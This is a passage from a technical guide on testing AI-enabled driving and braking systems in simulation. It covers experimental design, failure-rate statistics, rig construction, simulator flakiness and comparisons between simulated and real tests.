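The methods work best in combination. The Department of Defense advises testers to start with large batches of fast, simple simulations and use the results to narrow the choice of conditions for slower, more accurate tests. If the simulations show that the car always stops from 20 km/h and never from a much higher speed, another run at either speed adds little information. The slower tests should cover the speeds in between, where the outcome is uncertain.

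### Why designed experiments can mislead

Stopping distance rises smoothly with speed, so measurements at 10 and 15 metres per second allow a good estimate at 12. Designed experiments depend on this kind of regularity. They assume that the response is continuous between test points, and that the variation observed at those points limits how wrong a prediction between them can be. The Department of Defense argues in its February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems that learned models often lack this regularity. If neither assumption is true, the tester will overestimate how predictable the system is and miss its worst behaviour.

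A detector might work well at every sun height from 0 to 60 degrees except between 27 and 29 degrees, where glare on a wet road hides pedestrians. If the team tests at 0, 20, 40 and 60 degrees and repeats each test 50 times, all 200 runs could succeed. The fitted curve would then be flat, with a narrow error band even at 28 degrees, where the system fails. More repetitions at the same four angles would only narrow the band further.

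A finer grid catches the problem but requires far more runs. Steps of two degrees require 31 levels, and five factors with 31 levels each have more than 28 million combinations. Random sampling needs far fewer runs if only the sun's height matters. Each run has a one-in-thirty chance of falling in the band where the detector fails, so 89 runs have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. If the failure also needs an equally narrow range of a second factor, the number rises to about 2,700. A search can be much faster if the detector's performance declines gradually as the sun approaches the band, but if performance drops abruptly, the search has no trend to follow and may do no better than random sampling.

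Physical systems can also change behaviour abruptly, but engineers usually know where to expect it. The department gives the example of an aircraft, whose behaviour changes sharply near the speed of sound, as physics predicts. For most learned models, no theory predicts where such changes will occur. Poor performance can occur in patches throughout the range of operating conditions, not only at the edges, which also makes it hard to describe to users.

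The argument does not rule out designed experiments. The Department of Defense suggests that they may be adequate for measuring average performance, and seven months later its guidebook on autonomous systems still treated them as a core technique. The advice is consistent if testers check the assumption of smoothness. In simulation, they can do this with little effort by running a few hundred extra scenarios at random settings between the design points and comparing the results with the formula's predictions. Large errors concentrated in one region are a reason to examine it more closely. Small errors everywhere are reassuring about typical behaviour, but the extra runs could still miss a region of large errors narrower than the spacing between them.

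### Average and worst-case performance

Two braking systems could each fail in 1% of encounters, one at apparently unrelated moments and the other always and only when the sun is low and directly ahead. A test of average performance would give both the same score. But for part of every clear morning, the second system would not protect a driver who commutes towards the sunrise.

The Department of Defense concludes that systems with learned components will typically need separate tests of average and worst-case performance. To measure the average, testers need scenarios that match real use, very few of which will have a low sun. To find the worst case, they need to concentrate on low-sun scenarios as soon as they suspect a problem, so the tests no longer match real use. The department suggests finding the worst case through sequential red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and use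 each result to plan the next attack. In some cases, mathematical analysis of the trained model can also give an upper bound on the model's error.

The two tests need different pass rules. The rule for average performance can be a maximum failure rate, such as no more than one collision in 100 encounters. Requiring that testers find no failures is a bad rule for the worst case. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* cites the image of a panda that a network classified as a gibbon, and related work suggesting that testers can always find such counterexamples. On this view, one wrong answer does not prove an AI system defective, and only statistics over many cases can show whether it is.

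That is persuasive for harmless errors, but it goes too far for a braking system. A single collision may lead testers to a region of failures, as with the low sun, and that region may be dangerous even if it is rare. A more useful rule fixes the amount of searching and specifies what must happen to each plausible, serious failure found. The developers might repair it, add a simpler monitor that takes over in those conditions, or restrict where the system may operate. Users can also accept the risk, but they should do so knowingly.

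Developers sometimes have to accept a slightly higher average error to train a model that avoids extreme errors, which is often sensible for a system that controls brakes. They need to repeat both tests on each retrained version. If they trained it on the old failure scenarios, passing those scenarios is weak evidence of how it will perform in other conditions.

### How many runs without a failure

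Suppose that a team draws its scenarios at random and the system passes every run. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If the system fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, it passes all n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the result leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

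If a component completes n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n for large n. The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above this bound, all n runwould pass less than 5% of the time.

| Runs, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a system failing in 1% of runs passes them all | Chance that a system failing in 0.1% of runs passes them all |
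|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 92% | 99% |
| 59 | 5% | 55% | 94% |
| 299 | 1% | 5% | 74% |

Eight successful runs are compatible with a system that fails almost one time in three. The table also shows that a rule of zero failures can reject a good system. If the requirement is a failure rate of at most 5%, a system that fails in only 1% of runs easily meets it, yet has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 runs. The team could instead plan 93 runs and allow one failure. This gives the same protection against accepting a bad system and raises the good system's chance of passing from 55% to 76%. But the team must choose that rule at the start, because adding 34 runs only after a failure in the first 59 makes a bad system more likely to pass.

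Even a low bound on the failure rate per run can allow many accidents. If 10,000 cars each have ten such encounters a year, a failure rate of 1% means 1,000 failures a year. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the team needs almost 30,000 runs without a failure, which is practical only in simulation.

The bound applies only to the simulated world. If simulated brakes respond faster than real ones, even a million successful runs will not reveal the difference. Live data can help correct the estimate. The runs must also be independent, because repeating one scenario 299 times in a simulator that always produces the same result provides no more evidence than running it once.

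The bound also holds only for the mix of scenarios the team sampled. Suppose the system fails in 0.5% of encounters in daylight and 8% at dusk. If 10% of the simulated runs are at dusk, the failure rate in the simulator is 1.25%. If 40% of real encounters are at dusk, the rate in service is 3.5%, even with a perfect simulator. A team that records the results for each condition can recalculate the rate for a different mix, but it needs enough runs in each condition. Of 299 successful runs, only about 30 would be at dusk, so the upper bound on the failure rate at dusk would be 9.5%.

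A team cannot estimate a failure rate from runs that were part of a search for failures. If a search finds 40 collisions in 500 runs, the 8% mostly reflects how well the search works, because the search kept returning to scenarios that came close to failing. If the search finds nothing, the zero-failure formula does not apply either, because each run depended on the earlier ones. Importance sampling, which oversamples rare conditions and corrects for it afterwards, can estimate a rate, but it requires knowing how likely each scenario was under the sampling plan and how likely it is in real use. An ordinary failure search does not provide either probability, so a team that wants both a list of weaknesses and a failure rate needs two sets of runs.

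## Building the rig and connecting the AI component

A software-in-the-loop rig for running a team's scenarios usually has seven parts: a simulator, sensor models, an interface layer, the software under test, a model of the vehicle, a logger and a scoring program. Only the software under test will go into service, but a fault in any of the other six parts can produce a false pass or a false failure.

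### The parts of a rig

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe a small rig in detail. They built it around a model car that has a camera and a depth sensor and steers past obstacles on an indoor track. The rig can run a test entirely in software or send commands to the physical car.

The simulator contains the scene and moves everything in it. One such simulator runs on Unity, a game engine. Its track was generated from the measured lane edges of a real track, and the track's surface uses high-resolution photographs of the real floor.

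Sensor models turn the scene into the data a sensor would deliver. The simulated depth sensor produces images of the same size as the real one and supplies matching lens parameters, because the software needs them to turn each pixel into a point in space. For a pixel in column i at depth z, the sideways position is

x = (i − cₓ) · z / fₓ

where cₓ is the column at the optical centre and fₓ is the focal length in pixels. If the rig supplied a focal length 10% too long, every obstacle would appear about 9% closer to the car's centre line than it really was, and the planner might swerve when it had room to pass.

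The interface layer carries data between the parts and converts it where necessary. Lambertenghi and colleagues used ROS, a robotics toolkit in which separate programs exchange messages on named channels. The driving software reads the same channel whether the images come from the simulator or the camera, so the team can switch between them without changing the software. Some of the conversion affects how the car drives. One of the study's two driving systems produces target points and speeds, and two further programs turn these into throttle, steering and brake commands. A team has to decide whether such programs belong to the product or to the rig. If the real car uses different ones, the team has tested a different system from the one it will field.

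The software under test was either a neural network that maps camera images directly to driving commands or a modular system that groups depth readings to find obstacles and then plans a path. Only the network is an AI component in the sense used here, because the modular system finds obstacles using fixed rules.

The vehicle model calculates how the car moves after each command. In a factory or a power station, a process model would instead calculate, for example, how a tank's temperature changes after a valve opens.

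The logger should record every input, output and true position, with the time and the software version. Simulators do not always supply all of this data. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, does not record how many pedestrians and vehicles it managed to place in the scene. If it fails to place the pedestrian that a test depends on, the car drives along an empty road and passes the test. The team therefore needs its own record of which objects were present in each run.

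The scoring program applies the pass limits to the log. Lambertenghi and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. They also measured how far each simulated path departed from the real one, using the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, and neither turns back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let both finish. Before trusting any scoring program, a team should run it on a log with a known collision and one with a known near miss.

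### One cycle, and the effect of a late answer

In this rig, a camera frame arrives every 50 milliseconds. The simulator needs about 12.5 milliseconds to produce a frame. The driving software starts work as soon as the frame arrives. The neural network takes about 15 milliseconds and the modular system about 20. Even the slower system finishes 32.5 milliseconds after the simulator starts drawing, which leaves 17.5 milliseconds for sending data and for the occasional slow frame. Lambertenghi and colleagues timed 5,000 samples and found that the car received a command about every 50.5 milliseconds.

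That last figure measures only how often commands arrive. A rig can issue a command every 50 milliseconds even though each one is based on an image that is half a second old, so the team has to log both when each frame was current and when the resulting command took effect.

If the model takes 70 milliseconds instead of 20, the result depends on how the rig handles frames that arrive while the model is busy. The table shows three possibilities for a car travelling at 14 metres per second.

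| What the rig does with a 70-millisecond model | Age of the information after five seconds of driving | Distance the car covers in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Stops simulated time until the answer arrives | No extra delay | None |
| Gives the model the newest frame and drops the others | At most 120 milliseconds | 1.7 metres |
| Keeps every frame in a queue | About 2 seconds | 28 metres |

If the rig queues frames, each one adds 20 milliseconds to the backlog, so the car performs well at first and then steadily worse. In the earlier example of a pedestrian 25 metres ahead, the car had 11 metres to spare. It would still stop in time if the rig dropped frames, but if the rig queued them, it would hit the pedestrian before the brakes came on.

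A rig that pauses simulated time while the model computes is the most misleading kind, because it hides the model's delay. This arrangement is common. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin describe the usual closed loop as a series of fixed steps of, say, 0.05 seconds, in which the simulator supplies an observation and applies the driving command in the next step. A model that takes 700 milliseconds to compute a command would score as well as one that takes 7. The remedy is to measure the model's computing time on the intended computer and delay each command by that amount in simulated time.

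Lambertenghi and colleagues ran both driving systems on a workstation, even when the real car was driving, and sent the images over a local wireless network. This suited their experiment because it kept the computing time the same in every kind of test. But their timings, like SMIRK's, come from a computer other than the one in the car.

### Choosing the sensor data, the speed and the model

Rendered images, which the simulator draws from scratch, give the team full control over the scene. The team can move the sun, add rain or place a child behind a parked van, and it knows the true position of every object. Recorded images show real scenes, but they cannot change when the car brakes. Reconstructed scenes are a compromise. A program builds a three-dimensional scene from recordings and draws it from new viewpoints, so the car can leave the recorded path. The image usually gets worse as the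 car moves further from that path.

Generative models can also repaint rendered images to look like photographs. Lambertenghi and colleagues consider this promising but warn of visual errors, invented details and extra computing time. If the model paints a figure on the road, the detector may correctly report a person, but the scoring program checks only against the simulator's own objects and will count the braking as needless. Repainting that took 30 milliseconds per frame would bring the modular system's cycle to 62.5 milliseconds, too slow to keep up in real time with a camera that produces a frame every 50 milliseconds.

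A rig made entirely of software doesn't have to run in real time. If the simulator takes 12.5 milliseconds to draw a frame and the model takes 20 to process it, the two can complete 50 milliseconds of driving in 32.5, about one and a half times as fast as reality. More detailed simulators can be much slower. The CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* took about 13 minutes each on average, so the 299 runs needed to support a 1% failure limit would occupy one machine for almost 65 hours. Most teams would gain more from running several copies at once than from speeding up a single one. Once real hardware or a real car is in the loop, the rig has to run in real time, because the wheels keep turning whether or not the next image is ready.

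The team also has to choose between the model as its developers trained it and the smaller, compressed copy that will ship. Compression often stores each of the model's numbers less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of 32. A detector that gave a distant pedestrian a confidence of 0.52 might now give 0.49, and if the system ignores everything below 0.5, it will miss the pedestrian. The development model is adequate for early searches, when engineers change it every day. Formal test runs should use the version that will ship, on the software libraries it will ship with. Before those runs, engineers can feed both versions the same few thousand stored frames and check every frame where their decisions differ.

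Preparing the images differently can have a similar effect. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, says AI systems need their own test guidance partly because they are sensitive to small and sometimes undetectable changes in their inputs. A rig that shrinks camera images with a different routine from the car's might introduce such a change in every frame.

### Joining the parts in steps

The Department of Defense recommends in its DevSecOps guidebook that developers first test each module alone, with simple stand-ins for its neighbours. They then replace the stand-ins with real modules, a few at a time, until they have assembled a whole subsystem. They work in small steps because a failed integration test shows the immediate fault, such as a wrong output or a program that has stopped responding, but generally not its cause.

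The number of possible causes of a fault grows quickly with the number of parts. Seven parts form 21 pairs, and any pair might have mismatched units, formats or times. If a team connects all seven at once and the car drives into a wall, the team may have to check all 21 pairs, and two faults may partly cancel each other. If the fault appears only when the seventh part is added to six that already work together, the team can start with the six new pairs.

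For the emergency-braking system, the team might begin with only the simulator and the vehicle model and command full braking at 14 metres per second. By the earlier calculation, the car should stop in 14 metres. If it stops in 20, the detector can't be the cause, because it isn't connected yet. Next, the team could add the logger, the scoring program and the brake module, along with a detector stand-in that reports the pedestrian's true position after a set delay. The team would then test the real detector on a single stored image with a known answer, then on the simulator's live images without control of the brakes, and finally in the closed loop.

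The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office set out a similar sequence in a 2024 guide to integrating AI into larger systems. The guide divides the work into preparation, execution and review, and lists five things to check: functionality, reliability, security, compatibility and interoperability. According to CSIAC, the department's later guidebook on AI-enabled systems includes the office's test strategy frameworks.

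In preparation, the braking team would write down each interface's units, rates and expected values, and agree on the versions to test. During execution, they would test functionality by checking that the brakes come on when the detector reports a pedestrian. To test reliability, they might run the system for ten hours or remove one frame in a hundred. For security, they could send false images or brake commands from another program on the network and see whether the system accepts them. Compatibility tests would check that the component works with the computer, operating system and libraries on which it must run, and interoperability tests would check that it can exchange usable data with other systems, such as the car's stability control. In review, the team would trace each failure to a part and decide which earlier checks to repeat after the repair.

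Testers need to be as suspicious of the rig as they are of the product. The Department of Defense advises reporting every test failure to the people who built the test environment, as well as to the developers of the modules involved, until the builders have found and corrected the environment's own flaws. It also accepts that a team may have to give up some realism to finish the rig on schedule. That is reasonable as long as someone writes down what the rig leaves out.

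### Boeing Starliner, December 2019

Testing in steps is safe only if it ends with a complete run. Boeing's Starliner, a space capsule with no AI component, shows what can happen without one. It launched without a crew on 20 December 2019, bound for the International Space Station. Its software had read the mission time from the Atlas V rocket at the wrong moment, so its clock was about 11 hours off. After separating from the rocket, the capsule missed the engine burn that should have put it into its planned orbit, and then used too much propellant to reach the station.

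While the capsule was in orbit, engineers rechecked its software and found another fault. Before re-entry the capsule discards its service module, which carries most of its engines. The software assigned the wrong thrusters for this manoeuvre, so the discarded module could have struck the capsule. Boeing sent up a correction, and the capsule landed safely on 22 December.

Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, told reporters in February 2020 that the company had tested the mission in segments because a continuous run would have taken more than 25 hours. The joint test with the rocket's software ended when the capsule separated from the rocket, just before the burn that would have exposed the clock error. Testers had replaced the service module with an emulator, a program that imitates hardware, and that test did not reveal the thruster fault.

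NASA and Boeing completed their review in July 2020 with 80 recommendations, 21 of them on testing and simulation. The recommendations included a full end-to-end test before each flight, using as much of the flight hardware as possible. The equivalent test for a braking system runs from when the driver switches on the car through the emergency stop and the restart afterwards. A rig that always starts with the car moving and every clock set would miss a fault like Starliner's.

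### When identical runs give different results

Simulator non-determinism can change whether a test passes, as well as the details of the run. Testers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with no change to the scenario or the software.

Some variation is deliberate. A simulator may drop a few laser readings or choose other drivers' actions at random. The team can reproduce such a run by fixing the seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws. Unintended variation is harder to control. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) traces it to physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency, in which a computer does several tasks at once. Computers round each addition, so adding the same three forces in a different order can change the last digit. In closed loop, this difference may shift the car slightly, which changes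 the next image and perhaps the next command.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) measured the effect in five set-ups that used two simulators, CARLA and BeamNG. They repeated randomly generated tests and recorded graded scores, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle. They define a test's soft flakiness as the difference between its highest and lowest scores over the repeats. A test has hard flakiness if it passes at least once and fails at least once.

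Depending on the set-up and the measure, the verdict changed in 1% to 74% of tests, and the score changed notably in 4% to 68%. The lowest rates came from a set-up that tested only lane-keeping. In one CARLA example, the car avoided a bicycle in one run and hit it in another, and both runs looked realistic. In another example, the car drove normally in one run, but in a repeat it left the road, crossed a car park and crashed into a building. A team might discard the second case as a simulator fault, but it couldn't discard the first from the log alone.

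Newer evidence from Osikowicz and colleagues shows how much the rate of flaky results depends on the set-up. They used 220 short CARLA routes, each with one dangerous event, and a driving system that ranked second in a 2024 competition. Results were flaky on 43.6% of the routes, up from just over 31% in the same researchers' earlier study. The rule against colliding with other vehicles was among those most affected. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only three of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. This shows that a low rate is achievable, but the difference can't be attributed to the simulator alone, because the driving systems and scenarios also differed and the MetaDrive scenes had no pedestrians.

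To see where runs diverge, Osikowicz and colleagues compared each observation and each command in one run with its counterpart in another. Each pair gets a similarity between 0 and 1, based on the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, and the overall similarity is the product:

S = ∏ (cosine similarity + 1) / 2

Ten seconds at 20 steps per second contain 200 observations and 200 commands. If every pair has a similarity of 0.999, the product of the 400 similarities is 0.67. The measure therefore picks up small differences, but it also falls as runs get longer even if the difference stays the same, so it is useful only for runs of equal length. The runs in CARLA varied considerably within the first ten seconds, while those in MetaDrive remained very similar over 120 seconds.

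Published rates of flakiness are not directly comparable, partly because repeating tests more often reveals more of it. If a scenario fails in one run out of five, a single run has a 20% chance of showing the failure, and ten runs have an 89% chance of showing it at least once. Amini and colleagues found that a random search that repeated each test and kept its worst score discovered between 12 and 888 more failures than one that ran each test once. Some increase is inevitable when testers keep the worst of several scores, but a count of failures from single runs is still a poor basis for comparing two versions of a system.

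Repeating tests is slow when each run takes 13 minutes. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise a flaky test from a single run. In three set-ups, the classifiers reached F1 scores of 85%, 82% and 96%; both missed flaky tests and false warnings lower this score. They left out the other two set-ups, one because of how much computing it needed and one because almost none of its tests changed verdict. A team could use the classifiers to choose which tests to repeat, but each new set-up would need its own training data.

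Discarding flaky tests takes less effort. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discards the 1% to 5% of tests that were flaky in its data. That may be acceptable when building a dataset, but it is dangerous when deciding whether to field a car. A scenario in which the car stops ten centimetres short is far more likely to change verdict between runs than one in which it stops five metres short, so discarding flaky tests tends to remove the close calls. It is better to repeat each flaky test a fixed number of times and report the share of runs that fail.

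A second simulator can help with flakiness as well as with finding the first one's errors. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running the same test on both simulators and giving more weight to results on which they agree.

Before the main test series, a team should measure how much its rig's results vary between identical runs. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) suggests repeating a scenario from the same start and finding the largest spread in position for any road user at any moment. The team compares this spread with the variation it can tolerate and, if the spread is too large, restricts the possible causes one at a time. A spread of two centimetres is harmless if the pass limit is a gap of one metre, but a serious problem if the car routinely stops five centimetres from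 a pedestrian.

### Errors in units, clocks, inputs and versions

A rig can also give the same wrong answer every time. Suppose the simulator and the software use different units for the car's speed, one kilometres per hour and the other metres per second. The mismatch is more dangerous when it makes the car seem slower than it is, as when a faulty conversion turns a real speed of 14 metres per second into 14 kilometres per hour, or 3.9 metres per second. A system that should react four seconds before a collision would then react at 15.6 metres instead of 56. The car needs 14 metres to stop, so it would still pass, with 1.6 metres to spare. A pass/fail score would hide the mistake, but a log of the smallest gap would at least look odd.

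Clock errors arise when one part uses simulated time and another uses the computer's clock. If a rig takes 100 milliseconds to simulate 50, software that divides distance by the time elapsed on the computer's clock will calculate half the true speed. The error may vanish on a faster machine, which makes it hard to reproduce.

Engineers may be tempted to give the system perfect inputs because the simulator already has the position of every object. To find out which part caused their car's failures on the real track, Lambertenghi and colleagues bypassed perception and sent the true positions of obstacles to the planner, and the failures disappeared. This is a good way to diagnose a fault, but an engineer who forgets to switch perception back on will test the system without any of its perception errors.

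Version errors are usually simpler. The rig may load last week's model because someone saved the new one in another folder, or it may load the right model with old settings. The table lists a symptom and an easy check for each kind of fault.

| Fault in the rig | What the team may see | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched units | Values wrong by a constant factor, or strangely small safety margins | Send a known value through each interface and compare both ends |
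| Mismatched clocks | Results that change with the computer's workload | Run one scenario at normal and half speed |
| Varying simulator output | A new verdict after no change | Repeat one scenario at least ten times and record the spread |
| Perfect inputs | A new detector makes no difference to the results | Replace the camera image with a black one: a system that still brakes for the pedestrian is not using the camera |
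| Wrong software version | A repaired fault returns, or a new model gives exactly the old scores | Store a digital fingerprint of the model and settings with every log |

### Running the simulation with every build

Software teams often use continuous integration, in which a server assembles and tests the product after each change. A simulation rig can be part of this process. *Optimizing Defense AI with Simulation-Driven CI/CD* (Dorn, Ulloa and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at General Atomics, a maker of military drones. The server builds and tests each component separately, then runs the assembled software through simulated missions. It packages each component with the files it needs in a sealed bundle, called a container, that can run on different machines without being changed.

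The Department of Defense also expects test teams to use containers, since these give each test the same starting conditions and stop one test from overwriting another's files. But containers can't make a simulator repeatable if the simulator's results depend on the order in which its calculations finish.

Dorn and colleagues report that automation reduces the interactions between people and computers by 80% to 90%, based on a model of the steps a tester would take under the old and new procedures. This figure is the company's own estimate of saved effort and does not measure whether the automated tests find more faults.

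The simplest approach is to run the tests whenever a developer submits a change. If that means too many runs, the Department of Defense suggests running them nightly, on request or only after changes to certain modules. At 13 minutes per scenario, one machine can run 36 in an eight-hour night. A team might therefore run five short scenarios after each change, the 36 most informative ones overnight and the full set before a release.

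Flaky tests cause particular trouble here. If each of 100 scenarios has a 1% chance of a false failure, 63% of builds will contain at least one. *SensoDat* (2024), which presents a dataset of simulated driving tests, notes that such failures break the build even when the fault lies only in the test code. Developers soon learn to rerun the tests. If they can run a scenario up to three times and keep any pass, a car that fails it half the time will pass 87.5% of the time. The server should therefore store every attempt, and the team should set the number of repeats before anyone sees a result.

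## What simulated tests catch and what they miss

A rig can give the same result on every run and still not match how the real system behaves. To check, a team has to run the same scenarios on the real system. Lambertenghi and colleagues did this with the model car described in the previous section. They ran the same tracks in software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed-reality and live tests, so they could also see which real elements changed the result when they were left out.

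### The same tracks in four kinds of test

The main track, in a robotics lab, was a loop about four metres across with seven curves. The easier layout had two obstacles in plain view on straight stretches. The harder layout had one obstacle in a turn and another just after it. A second track, in a larger room with a cluttered background, had a different floor colour, narrower lane markings and no centre line.

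Infrared cameras measured the car's position 100 times a second. For the vehicle-in-the-loop test, the simulator placed its copy of the car at the measured position before drawing each image. For the mixed-reality test, software compared the real and simulated depth readings at each pixel and kept the nearer one, so a simulated obstacle hid whatever lay behind it.

The neural network had learned to drive from 50 laps of the lab and had no training images from the larger room. The modular system needed no training. In the lab, the researchers ran each system live at least five times, continuing until it had four successful runs. They then repeated each of the other tests the same number of times. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or outside the lane.

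| Driving system and track | Real car | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, easier layout | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, easier layout | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network, harder layout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, harder layout | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Network, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
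| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

On the easier layout, every test gave the right verdict. On the harder one, software-in-the-loop simulation was wrong about both systems. It predicted failures for the network, which drove the real track without any. It also made the modular system look more reliable than it was, since that system left the lane twice and hit an obstacle twice on the real track.

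In the new room, the network completed every simulated run, but the real car covered on average only 37% of the track before leaving the lane. The same simulator had therefore understated the same network's real performance on one track and overstated it on another, so a team can't correct for the error by treating its simulator as generally too strict or too lenient.

The modular system failed two of eight vehicle-in-the-loop runs and four of eight real ones, but the failures didn't match. In the vehicle-in-the-loop runs, the collision involved a different obstacle, and the car left the lane in a different place. In mixed reality, the collisions happened where the real ones did, and the lane departures differed slightly in place and timing. Comparing only failure rates can make a test look more realistic than it is, so a team should also compare where and how the runs failed.

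### Tracing the cause

The modular system stopped failing once its planner received the true positions of the obstacles. It completed all eight runs on the harder layout, both in simulation and with the real car, and the distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The planner and controls could evidently handle the track, so the fault was in perception.

The experiment doesn't show which part of perception caused the failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute them to obstacles that came into view late. Using true positions removes sensor noise, but it probably also gives the planner an obstacle's position before the sensor could have detected it. Engineers could separate the two causes by withholding each true position until the obstacle was within the sensor's view.

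They could not bypass perception in the network, because it has no separate planner, but two other tests show how much the images mattered. In both the vehicle-in-the-loop and the mixed-reality test, the real car moved on the real floor, and the main difference was in the images. The network failed in all five runs with fully simulated images and never failed with mostly real ones. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, simulated views of obstacles scored 0.21 against the real camera image, and mixed views scored 0.93. The network had trained on real images, and the simulated ones were apparently too unfamiliar for it to handle the harder layout. In the new room, the real surroundings were unfamiliar, and the simulator probably did not reproduce the features that confused the network.

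The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. When the researchers replayed the same steering commands on both, the real car's turning radius averaged 1.79 metres to the left and 1.14 metres to the right. The simulated car's radius was 0.98 metres in both directions, 45% too tight on the left and 14% too tight on the right. The researchers suspect that the real car steers unevenly and that the simulated car was calibrated on right turns.

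The speed figures are harder to interpret because they conflict with the distances. In three-second trials with the same throttle, the simulated car's reported average speed was 0.18 metres per second, 70% lower than the real car's 0.61. Yet the simulated car reportedly travelled 30% further, which is impossible in the same time at a lower average speed. The paper doesn't explain the conflict. The simulated speed was clearly wrong, but the size and even the direction of the error are uncertain.

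These motion errors do not seem to have changed any test result. The vehicle-in-the-loop test removed almost all of them, and the network still failed every run. A driving system in closed loop can correct for a car that turns too tightly, but correcting takes time and space, so the same errors might matter more in an emergency stop from 70 km/h.

### How far eight runs can carry a conclusion

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if two sets of runs had the same failure rate. For the network on the harder layout, which failed in none of five real runs and all five simulated ones, the two-sided probability is about 0.008. It is about 0.08 for the modular system and 0.10 for the network in the new room. Only the first result, the simulation's false alarm, is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

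With only three runs of each kind, the comparison in the new room could not have passed that threshold, because even the most uneven split possible gives a p-value of 0.10. A fourth run of each kind with the same outcome would have lowered it to 0.03.

The modular system's real runs continued until the fourth success, so the eighth run had to be a success, and four failures in eight probably understates the true failure rate a little. Four failures in eight is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from 16% to 84%, so the real and mixed-reality failure rates could differ widely despite the apparent match.

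More runs on the same track would narrow these ranges but would not show how often the simulator would be wrong on layouts beyond the three in the study. The probabilities describe only how much the result varies from run to run on one layout.

The car was also small. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), an earlier study that used the same open-source platform, gives its scale as 1:16. A car that small has practically no suspension, and it drove indoors at walking pace or slower. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution in their mapping study that small-scale physical tests alone do not establish how a full-size vehicle will behave. The model-car study's simulator was also not fully photorealistic, which may have exaggerated its disagreements with the physical car. Its researchers expect similar disagreements between industrial simulators and full-size cars, though of a different magnitude.

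There is even less evidence about the more dangerous error, false confidence, for AI components. The modular system has no learned part, so the false confidence on the harder layout came from a depth sensor and fixed rules. Only the three runs in the new room show false confidence in a neural network. The study shows that a simulator can err in both directions and demonstrates a good way to find the cause, but it does not provide an error rate that another team could apply to its own simulator.

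### When simulators disagree with each other

Live runs with full-size cars are expensive, so researchers often compare one simulator with another. If two simulators produce different test results for the same scenario, at least one must be wrong about the real car, but both may be wrong even when they agree.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* compares three lane-keeping systems in three simulators. On 16 fairly ordinary roads, with ten runs each, every system stayed in its lane in every simulator. Results differed between simulators when a search was used to find difficult roads. On average, only 47% of the failures found in a single simulator were confirmed in the others. On one 70-metre road with three curves, the same system kept its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two.

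Searching in two simulators at once raised the average share of confirmed failures to 70%, but the benefit depended on the system under test. With one pair of simulators, the share was 98% or 99% for two of the lane-keeping systems and 25% for the third. Even when two simulators agree, then, another simulator may give a different result. No real car drove these roads, so a failure that occurred in only one simulator could still be genuine.

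Simulators differ most when one is much simpler than the other. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator to test Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, and FrenetiX, a motion planner. For Autoware Mini, the simple simulator supplied the true positions of obstacles instead of laser readings and used a simplified formula for the car's motion. The two simulators gave the same verdict on 78.5% of the Autoware Mini scenarios and 62.3% of the FrenetiX ones.

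These percentages overstate how well the simulators agree, because nearly all the agreements were passes. Only 1.7% of the scenarios failed in both simulators. The observed agreement is no better than chance, since the failure rates in the paper imply that two simulators with unrelated verdicts would still agree on about 77% and 67% of the scenarios. The paper's text and its detailed rates conflict on whether missed failures or false alarms were more common, but on either reading the simple simulator reproduced at most about a quarter of the failures found by the detailed one.

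The simple simulator was especially poor at finding failures in a scenario where a slower car cuts in ahead. In searches of equal length, it completed an average of 612 tests without finding a failure that could be confirmed in the detailed simulator. The detailed simulator, used alone, completed 320 tests and found about 129 failures. Sorokin and colleagues also took a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in the detailed one. In the pedestrian-braking scenario, 20% failed. For FrenetiX, 16% failed.

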